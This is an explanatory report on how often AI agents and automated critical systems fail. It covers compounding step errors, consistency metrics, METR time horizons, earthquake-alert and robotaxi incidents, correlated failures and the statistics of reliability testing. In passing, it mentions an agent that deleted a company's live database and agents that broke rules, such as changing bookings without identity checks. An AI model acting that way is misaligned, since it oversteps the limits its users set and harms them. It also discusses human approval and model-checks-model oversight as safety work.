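An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an even chance of completing a 69-step task. To complete 99% of its 100-step tasks, it could average only about one mistake per 10,000 steps. An agent can therefore look nearly perfect on short demonstration tasks but fail most long ones. Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long with about the same chance of success.

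Real agents often do better than this, mainly because they can correct mistakes. A coding agent that makes a typo, for example, can fix it when the computer reports an error. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps leave lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But the agent has to see the error to fix it. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that can't fix a bug because the software around it doesn't show it all the error messages. The agent also has to be able to undo the step, which it can't do if it has deleted the only copy of a file.

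Mistakes may also not be independent, because they may cluster in a few tasks that the agent doesn't understand. In an extreme case, an agent gets every step wrong in one task out of 100 and every step right in the other 99. Its average success per step is still 99%, but it completes 99% of its tasks instead of 37%. Clustering can also make the completion rate lower than the formula predicts if developers measured the 99% on separate steps, each with correct starting information. In a real task, an agent that misreads a customer's request at step 3 may spend the next 50 steps solving the wrong problem.

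The formula is most useful for showing that small differences in error rates matter a great deal over long tasks. It can't predict a particular agent's success rate without data on how the agent's errors cluster and how many it corrects.

### Counting a task as solved only if every attempt succeeds

Benchmarks usually report how often a model succeeds on one attempt, a measure called pass@1. Some report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass@*k* suits a mathematician who needs one correct proof and can discard the failed attempts. An airline whose agent must handle every refund correctly needs pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. Yao and colleagues proposed this measure in 2024, along with a test of customer service agents.

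To estimate it, researchers run a task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and calculate how often *k* attempts picked at random from those runs would all be successes:

**pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)**

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *c*. If a model gets a question right in five of six runs, its pass@1 is 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the six runs include a success. Its pass^4 is 33%, because only five of the 15 possible sets of four runs avoid the failure.

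*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this to questions that are easy for most people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants. Models attempt each variant four times and pass a family only if all 16 answers are correct. The five best of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt, but passed only 86% of the families on average.

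That gap is smaller than it would be if errors were independent. The third column below shows the simple formula's result, which is each model's single-attempt score raised to the 16th power.

| Model | One attempt | All 16, if independent | All 16, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
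| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 8% | 49.7% |

The formula is too pessimistic because a model that gets a question right once usually gets it right again. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six recorded runs, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. Trying again or taking a vote can help only with the questions that the model sometimes gets right.

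Errors were much less predictable between variants of a question. When one of the 12 best models made errors in a family of variants, it usually got only one question wrong. The share of families these models passed was only 2 to 8 percentage points higher than if failures on the variants had been independent. If the failures had come from a missing skill, a model should have failed several variants in a family together. A user who sees an agent succeed on one example therefore learns less than they might expect about how it will handle a nearly identical case.

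These figures don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong, and nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. Individual human testers answered the original question in each family correctly 91% of the time, a lower score than the best models got on a single attempt. The testers didn't answer each question 16 times, so the study can't show whether people are more consistent than the models.

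Consistency also depends on how much computation the user pays for. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 68% of the families when it reasoned more before each answer, up from 35%. The extra reasoning helped much more with text and arithmetic than with images.

### Consistency in agents

*Humanity's First Exam* asks single questions and gives models no tools. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks. One set had 165 tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files. The other had 26 in which a simulated airline customer made a request, such as for a refund. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random to see whether performance held up.

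Over about 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably, but the researchers' overall reliability score improved only slightly. The score rose moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on the web and file tasks. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed on another run. They handled broken tools well but were surprisingly sensitive to wording, so "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" could lead to different results.

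Other aspects improved more. Recent models estimated their own chance of success more accurately and committed fewer rule violations, such as changing a booking without checking the customer's identity. Their most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

This is the main evidence that reliability lags behind capability, but the score measures something narrower than the failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separated reliability from accuracy. Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average over all tasks of

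**(2p − 1)²**

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from one success in five runs to four in five scores 0.36 both times, although its failure rate has fallen from 80% to 20%. An agent that goes from failing every time to succeeding four times in five gets a *worse* score.

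Consistency is worth measuring because a tool that usually succeeds at a task but sometimes fails unexpectedly does more harm than one that always fails. People learn not to use the second tool for that task. But the failure rate can fall rapidly while the consistency score stays flat, and the argument that failures will grow depends on the failure rate.

The results are also becoming dated. The newest models tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which came out before the models at the top of *Humanity's First Exam*. The customer service test is small, too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the marking scheme. An agent that correctly handled one of those would have looked unreliable.

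### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR measures agents by the length of task they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers first time skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. They then run an agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a person needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. This length indicates how hard the task is rather than how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

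The horizon is much shorter when a higher success rate is required. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. For its predecessor, o3, the figures were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes, so the 50% horizon rose by about half and the 80% horizon by a quarter.

If an agent had the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, but the actual figure is 25. Length is only one of the things that make a task hard for an agent, so it fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some long ones. METR found that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Once a manager had found out which tasks were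 in the first third, they could assign those with some confidence.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Extending GPT-5's curve beyond the data would put its 99% horizon at roughly 30 seconds. That number is too uncertain to rely on, but it gives an idea of how much shorter the horizon can be at the reliability a business would want from unattended software than at 50%.

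Even the 50% horizon is hard to measure for the newest models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The trend is more certain than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in how long the tasks take humans. The estimated doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

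METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that software can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still lagged where the work called for judgment. The models also designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

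### Better at the same tasks, but trusted with harder ones

One reading of this evidence is that agents are rapidly becoming more reliable. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates over the years, and METR expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra failed about 17% of the question families and GPT-6.2 Astra failed 8%. Claude Fable 5.1 failed half of them and Claude Fable 5.2 failed a quarter. All four models came out after late July 2026, so these failure rates roughly halved within about four months.

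Agents are also improving rapidly at paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5.

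Success on the index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, but the failure rate fell by only 40%, from 97.5% to 58.7%. If people had given agents 1.7 times as many such projects, the number of failures would have stayed the same. Other tests of real work give a similar impression. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

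The other reading is that reliability lags while people give agents longer tasks and wider permissions. This can happen even if agents improve rapidly on any fixed task, as METR's curve for GPT-5 shows. Suppose a later model has a curve of the same shape but horizons eight times as long, which is a year of progress if horizons double every four months, the pace Newsroom America gives. The failure rate on a task that takes a person 25 minutes would fall from 20% to about 4%. Failures on these tasks would increase only if people assigned more than four times as many of them.

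But people who see an agent do well on 25-minute tasks may start giving it 200-minute tasks. The failure rate on those would be 20%, the same as on the short tasks a year earlier, and each failure would spoil more work. If users keep extending the tasks until failures become annoying, the failure rate they experience could stay about the same however good the models get.

The numbers in this example are rough. At Cotra's slower pace for 2019 to 2025, a little under two doublings a year, the failure rate on the short task would fall only to about 8%. The same multiple of task length may also be a larger improvement at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for agents hardly changes as tasks lengthen from 2 minutes to 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

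There is stronger evidence that agents are improving on fixed tasks than that they aren't, since the Princeton results mostly concern a kind of consistency that can stay flat while failures become rarer. Whether agents fail less often in use is unknown, because the companies that run them don't publish counts of tasks and failures. The argument's third premise, that the failure rate doesn't fall as fast as use grows, is plausible for agents mainly because users keep changing what they ask for.

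An agent's permissions affect how much damage a failure does rather than how often the agent fails. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic. The average failure rate can therefore fall while the total damage grows, if agents that could once only draft emails can now also delete them. Rabanser and colleagues leave rule-breaking out of their overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would get a good average.

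They also argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more it does without supervision. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest can be useful to a programmer who reads its code before running it, but it would be unacceptable if it worked alone. Requiring a person to approve every action restores some protection, although someone who has approved 200 harmless commands may not read the next one carefully. Restricting what the agent can reach is often safer. An agent that works on a copy of a database can make the same mistake as the Replit agent without affecting the live data.

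## Critical systems: growing use and failures that happen together

An agent that deletes a database harms one company and its customers. A similar mistake in a power grid, a warning system or a weapon could endanger thousands of people. Arnold and Toner's 2021 forecast relies on AI spreading into systems like these. The danger depends partly on whether the AI gives advice or acts by itself. An operator can ignore bad advice from a maintenance tool, but has no time to overrule software that acts within seconds.

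### What critical systems use AI for

Power stations, waterworks and factories run on operational technology, the computers that control pumps, valves and other physical equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, led seven other agencies in writing official guidance titled *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. NSA (2025) announced its release on December 3.

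The guidance lists uses of AI by how close they are to the machinery. Some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. Models further from the machinery are mostly used to spot early signs of trouble, predict when equipment will need maintenance and recommend actions to operators. Language models are typically used in the business offices, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The list mixes established uses with potential ones and gives no numbers, so it doesn't show how fast any of them is growing.

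The agencies want owners to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because the models can produce plausible but false data.

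Suppliers now build AI into equipment, so owners may acquire it without seeking it out. One example is a model that predicts changes in a power grid's frequency. The agencies advise buyers to ask what AI a product contains and to insist on being able to turn it off.

Advisory tools can also cause harm. The guidance describes an imaginary company that wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk in its assessment is that staff might replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be worse, especially if engineers had stopped inspecting the generators themselves. False alarms are a problem too. Suppose a utility checks 1,000 generators every day and one develops a fault each month. If the model wrongly flags 1% of healthy generators each day, staff will get about 300 false alarms for every real fault, and they may soon stop checking the alarms.

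Automation and AI need separate counts because more automation does not necessarily mean more AI. Aircraft autopilots and financial trading programs have acted for decades without a person approving each decision, but much of that software follows rules that engineers wrote by hand.

BlackSea Technologies has delivered more than 100 of its GARC unmanned boats, according to The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California*. The boats carry up to 1,000 pounds for missions that include surveillance and strikes, and they can run autonomously or by remote control. A boat that steers itself doesn't necessarily choose its own targets, and the number delivered doesn't show how often crews run the boats autonomously.

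The clearest growth is in emergency warning. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts, which uses phones as earthquake sensors, began sending alerts based on phone readings in New Zealand and Greece in April 2021 and covered 98 countries by the end of 2023 (Stogaitis, 2025, *Android Earthquake Alerts*). It now covers more than 200 countries and regions and has delivered over a billion alerts (Kerns, 2026, *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter*). The system evidently sends alerts without human review, since its first alert for an April 2025 earthquake in Turkey went out eight seconds after the earthquake began, too soon for a person to check it.

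### The earthquake in Turkey

An earthquake sends out fast P-waves, followed by slower S-waves that do more damage. When a stationary phone detects a P-wave, it sends a message with its rough location to Google's servers. The servers combine messages from many phones, estimate the earthquake's position and magnitude, and send alerts to places the S-wave has not yet reached. Light shaking calls for a "Be Aware" alert, while stronger shaking calls for a "Take Action" alert, which fills the screen and sounds an alarm even on a silenced phone.

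At 4:17 a.m. on February 6, 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southeastern Turkey. Google's system estimated the magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9, according to BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the system underestimated the energy by a factor of more than 20,000. Google sent 469 Take Action alerts, when it could have sent them to ten million people with up to 35 seconds of warning. About half a million people got a milder alert, which would not have woken anyone who was asleep.

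The system also underestimated a second large earthquake later that day and sent 8,158 Take Action alerts. The two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people. Nobody knows how many a warning could have saved, because many were asleep in buildings that collapsed.

The failure is well established, but AI's role in it is not. Google's engineers built the original detector from the physics of seismic waves, without machine learning. Dumé (2025), in *Android phone network makes an effective early warning system for earthquakes*, describes a method that estimates magnitude from the waves' arrival times and strength, which a program can do with fixed formulas. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1546* (2026) nevertheless lists the case as an AI incident, in a record dated more than three years after the earthquake. If the system contains no learned model, neither its failure nor its rapid growth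 is evidence about AI.

The case is still useful evidence about automatic warnings. Google's researchers changed the algorithm and ran the 2023 earthquake through it again, and it produced ten million Take Action alerts. A repair should achieve at least this, since the researchers already knew the right answer. Stogaitis also reports that the median error of the first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 in three years. But the median describes ordinary earthquakes, and it would hardly change if the estimate for one enormous earthquake were off by three magnitude units.

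Google's user survey has a similar gap. The survey period began the day before the Turkish earthquake, but the survey covered only people who had received an alert, so it left out the millions who should have received one and didn't. Of about 1.5 million respondents, 36% said the alert had arrived before the shaking, according to Dumé.

### The Navy boat and the school in Iran

On June 23, 2025, a support boat was towing an unmanned US Navy vessel at Channel Islands Harbor in California when the vessel's engine started, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561*. The unmanned vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. The boat's captain fell into the water, was rescued, and declined medical attention.

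Accounts of the cause differ. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the vessel had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but would not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. The Maritime Executive attributes the command to a human participant. A Reuters report in Taiwan News quotes an anonymous source who blamed human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boat's own systems and separate autonomy software. The source's account also covered a collision between two drone boats a few weeks later. If a person sent the wrong command, the boat carried it out correctly and no AI failed. If the autonomy software misread a message, the incident does count as an AI failure, although the fault could be in ordinary code that connects the two systems.

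The most serious allegation has the weakest evidence about AI's role. Atherton lists a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school on February 28, 2026, in which a "purportedly AI-enabled" targeting system was "reportedly implicated". The list does not describe what the system allegedly did. A model might have mistaken the school for a military site, ranked it highly as a target because an old database still listed it as a military site, or only summarized intelligence for officers who chose the target themselves. Each would call for a different remedy, and investigators would need the targeting records to tell them apart.

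### Caution or secrecy

None of the three cases establishes that a machine-learned model failed in a critical system, so they can't show that such failures are becoming more common. Operators' caution may explain why there is so little evidence. If they follow the agencies' guidance, most of their models only make recommendations, and people can catch errors before they affect the machinery.

Few failures would also be on record if companies kept them secret. Google told the BBC in 2023 that its earthquake alert system had "performed well". BBC reporters spent months asking people across the earthquake zone and could not find anyone who had received a Take Action alert before the first earthquake. Google's researchers published the details of the failure more than two years after it happened. Meanwhile, other countries were deciding how much to rely on the system. Harold Tobin, who directs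 an earthquake monitoring network in the Pacific Northwest, worried that some might not build their own because Google already had one.

Each explanation probably fits some sectors better than others. A utility might conceal the cause of a blackout, but it can't hide the blackout itself, so frequent large failures due to AI would be hard to conceal for long. A military can classify both the failure and the system. The lack of known disasters is therefore better evidence of safety for electricity than for weapons. The EU's postponed reporting duty for high-risk systems should eventually improve the evidence on critical infrastructure.

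### The same average, but a much worse day

Many systems can fail together because they share a model, a software update or another dependency. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It can greatly increase the number of systems that fail on the worst day, even if the average failure rate stays the same.

Suppose a country has 1,000 automated systems, and each fails on one day in 1,000. The systems might fail independently, or they might share a fault that makes them all fail on the same days.

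| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Days with ten or more failures | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Worst day in a typical decade | 6 failures | 1,000 failures |

A repair service that can handle ten failures a day would almost never fall behind in the first country. In the second, it would have nothing to do for years at a time, then face a hundred times as many failures as it could handle.

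Most real systems are somewhere in between. If *n* systems each fail on a given day with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, the variance in the daily number of failures is

**np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]**

The correlation is 0 if the systems fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. In this example, a correlation of 0.01 makes the variance 11 times as large as it would be with independent failures. Testing one system at a time would not reveal the correlation, since each would still fail on one day in 1,000.

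A fault shared by many systems also has to be triggered in many of them at the same time to cause many failures at once. Regulators estimated that every robotaxi in Waymo's flood recall had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Few cars meet a flooded road at the same time, but a power cut can affect every car in a neighborhood.

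### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But in uncertain cases a car could request confirmation from a remote human assistant that it was safe to go, and it waited for the answer.

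This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and the assistants fell behind. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that some cars stayed stopped at dark intersections while they waited for a response. The company suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and worked faster to park the cars or return them to depots.

Queues like this can grow suddenly. Suppose 20 assistants can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. They can keep up with 38 requests a minute, but at 50 the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait seven and a half minutes. The stopped cars also block traffic, including other robotaxis. Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a company that handles each car separately.

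Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car ended up driving on by itself. Waymo says the total includes some stops caused by ordinary traffic. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have crossed more than four signals per stop. The cars therefore did fairly well per intersection, and the trouble came from so many of them needing help from the same people at the same time.

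In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the agency counted 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire, and a third was in the way when firefighters arrived at the substation where the power cut had started.

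Waymo and the city disagree about the extent of the disruption. Waymo said it knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, but the city documented at least four and believes it missed others because its staff had more urgent work. SFMTA also complains that it can't see where each car stopped or for how long, because Waymo treats that data as confidential. SFMTA concedes that it often can't separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut.

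The power cut also increased demand for the emergency services that the cars obstructed. The city's emergency line received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58% more. An earthquake could have the same effect on a larger scale. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and warned that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could get in the way during a natural disaster. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, said that it would be a problem if thousands of robotaxis stopped.

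Almost none of this would show up in Waymo's crash rate.

### Shared repairs and different backups

After the power cut, Waymo added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also now mark an area as blacked out so that its cars ask for help less often. These changes should make a repeat less likely, but the cars still depend on remote assistants, and some other event could overwhelm them.

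Sharing software also makes repairs faster. Waymo's interim fix for flooded roads reached every affected car on the day of the incident. If each car had run different software, engineers would have had to find and fix the weakness many times over. So a shared model can reduce failures in the long run but also cause more of them to happen at once, particularly if a faulty update reaches the whole fleet before anyone notices.

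A backup of a different design can limit the damage when a system fails. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* describes how EQN, a separate phone-based system, performed during the same Turkish earthquake that Google's system underestimated. Both systems used the motion sensors in ordinary phones but analyzed the data differently, and Google's error did not affect EQN. A person who could receive alerts from either system would have been better protected than one who relied on two copies of Google's.

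Language models from different companies may not fail independently, since developers train them on much of the same public text. This matters to anyone who uses one model to check another. Suppose two models each answer 1% of questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one question in 10,000. If they always fail on the same questions, both will be wrong on one in 100, and the second model adds no protection. A company can measure the overlap by giving both models the same questions and counting how often they fail together. It should use questions from its own work, because two models might make different mistakes in arithmetic but the same ones about a rare piece of equipment.

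### How growth affects frequency and severity

Suppose the number of systems in the country grows from 1,000 to 5,000, and each still fails on one day in 1,000. The average rises from one failure a day to five, whether the systems fail independently or all at once. If they fail independently, the worst day in a typical decade goes from 6 failures to about 15. If a shared fault makes them all fail at once, this happens no more often than before, but 5,000 systems fail each time instead of 1,000.

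Harm can grow faster than the number of failures. Drivers and ambulances can go around one blocked intersection, but they may have no other route if the neighboring intersections are blocked too. Waymo could hire more remote assistants as its fleet grows, but it can't add street capacity. SFMTA therefore wants emergency planning requirements to increase with the size of a company's fleet and service area.

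The effect of growing use on how often critical systems fail is uncertain, because there are few public figures on use or failures. The effect on severity is easier to predict. When more systems depend on the same model, update or team of assistants, the largest possible failure grows, even if each system is as reliable as before. Advisory tools keep that risk smaller as long as operators can work without them. A city preparing for more robotaxis needs to know how many could stop at once and how quickly someone could move them, which crash rates and yearly incident counts don't show.

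## What testing can and cannot show

A utility that wants software to control its pumps needs to know beforehand how often the software will fail. Running the software many times and counting the failures works well if failures are common, but if they are rare, testers run out of time long before they have an answer.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* every time someone uses it, and one use doesn't affect the next. The chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees such a clean run can't conclude that *p* is zero, but can rule out any value of *p* that would have made the run very unlikely. The usual cutoff is 5%, so the highest plausible value of *p* satisfies

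**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

**p ≈ 3/n**

Statisticians use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the failure rate of a system that has not failed in testing. After 300 uses without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and after 3,000 that it is below 0.1%. A system whose true rate was exactly at the limit would fail three times on average during the test, and would have no failures only about 5% of the time.

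Any failure during a test of *n* uses raises the estimated upper limit on the failure rate. With one failure the limit is about 4.7/*n*, and with two it is 6.3/*n*. To show a rate below 0.1%, a tester who saw one failure would need about 4,700 uses instead of 3,000.

Many AI-enabled systems fail often enough for tests to measure their failure rates. If a language model answers 1% of questions wrongly, a test of 10,000 questions will produce about 100 errors. The margin of error, as a share of the measured rate, is roughly 1.96/√*x*, where *x* is the number of failures, so 100 errors give a margin of about 20%. Checking the answers takes the most work. To show that a diagnostic model errs in fewer than one case in 10,000, a hospital would need 30,000 correct answers and no wrong ones. A doctor who spent five minutes checking each answer would need 2,500 hours.

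### One failure in a billion hours

A common requirement for airliners, discussed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), is far stricter. It allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. That would still leave about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

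By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement takes three billion hours of operation without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one computer, or 34 years for 10,000 running at once.

Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter. Engineers running one copy of a system that only just met that standard would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. Running 10,000 copies would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli noted that budgets for such expensive systems rarely allowed more than ten copies.

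Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which a tester starts with some belief about the system and updates it as results come in. If the tester starts with no knowledge at all and sees *t₀* hours without a failure, the chance of a further *t* hours without one is

**t₀/(t₀ + t)**

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is only 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. Prior knowledge can improve these odds, but it would have to supply nearly all of the confidence in the system. For example, someone who can test for only 1,000 hours, but wants an even chance that the system will run for a million hours before failing, must more or less believe in that chance before the test begins.

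Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini report tests of a command and control system whose software engineers corrected after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely cause any. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

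Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, they will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But programmers make similar mistakes, especially on hard inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independent failures would produce. If shared mistakes made two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

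### How many miles it takes to measure road deaths

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to self-driving cars when Google's fleet had 55 of them. They found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

The current rate is almost the same, at 1.10 for 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026). NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) gives an estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, but the rate is usually higher in the second half of a year, so the full-year figure is a better benchmark. The table applies Kalra and Paddock's formulas to the 2025 rate and repeats their results for injuries.

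| What a developer wants to show | Deaths (1.10 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rate is no higher than this, from a clean run | 272 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.7 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The cars beat human drivers, if their true rate is 20% lower | 11.2 billion miles | 161 million miles |

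The last row comes from

**n = λ × (2.49/(h − λ))²**

where *h* is the human rate per mile and *λ* is the cars' true rate. The constant 2.49 sets the standard of proof. It limits the risk of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5%, and gives a fleet that really is safer an 80% chance of passing. As *λ* approaches *h*, the miles needed grow without limit. For cars only 5% safer than people, Kalra and Paddock calculated 215 billion miles.

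*Driving to Safety* concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone. It calculated that a fleet of 100 test cars, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour, would take about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Waymo's cars, at more than 4 million miles a week, would need about 53 years to drive the same distance.

The benchmark for human drivers is uncertain too. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* give 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, while NHTSA gives 1.02. NHTSA counts only people who die within 30 days of a crash on a public road. A developer using the first figure would need 268 million miles without a death, and one using the second would need 294 million. The difference would hardly matter for a car that was ten times safer than a human driver, but it could decide the result for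 one that was 5% safer.

### What 271.3 million miles settle

By June 2026, Waymo had driven enough driverless miles to settle whether its injury crash rate on city streets differs from the human benchmark. Its cars had been in about 182 such crashes, which gives a margin of error of around 15%, far smaller than the gap between the two rates.

Crashes with a serious injury or a death are much rarer. Waymo reports 55 fewer than its benchmark, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes when human drivers would have had about 58. A count of 3 is consistent with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8. Even the top of that range is 85% below the benchmark, so the advantage is very unlikely to be luck. But 3 crashes are too few to compare cities or to tell whether the cars are improving. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has the police report, so the count could rise. If it doubled to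 6, the reduction would still be about 90%.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of death rates. At the national rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would lead to about three deaths. The table shows the highest plausible death rate for Waymo, given different numbers of deaths.

| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles |
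| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

So even a perfect record would barely be enough to show that Waymo's cars were no deadlier than the average American driver. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways, rural roads and motorcycles, while Waymo's mileage comes from city streets.

The serious-injury figures are good indirect evidence about deaths, since whatever prevents serious crashes probably prevents many deadly ones. They aren't conclusive, because software could fail in an unusual way. For example, a vehicle might rarely hit anyone but not brake at all when it does.

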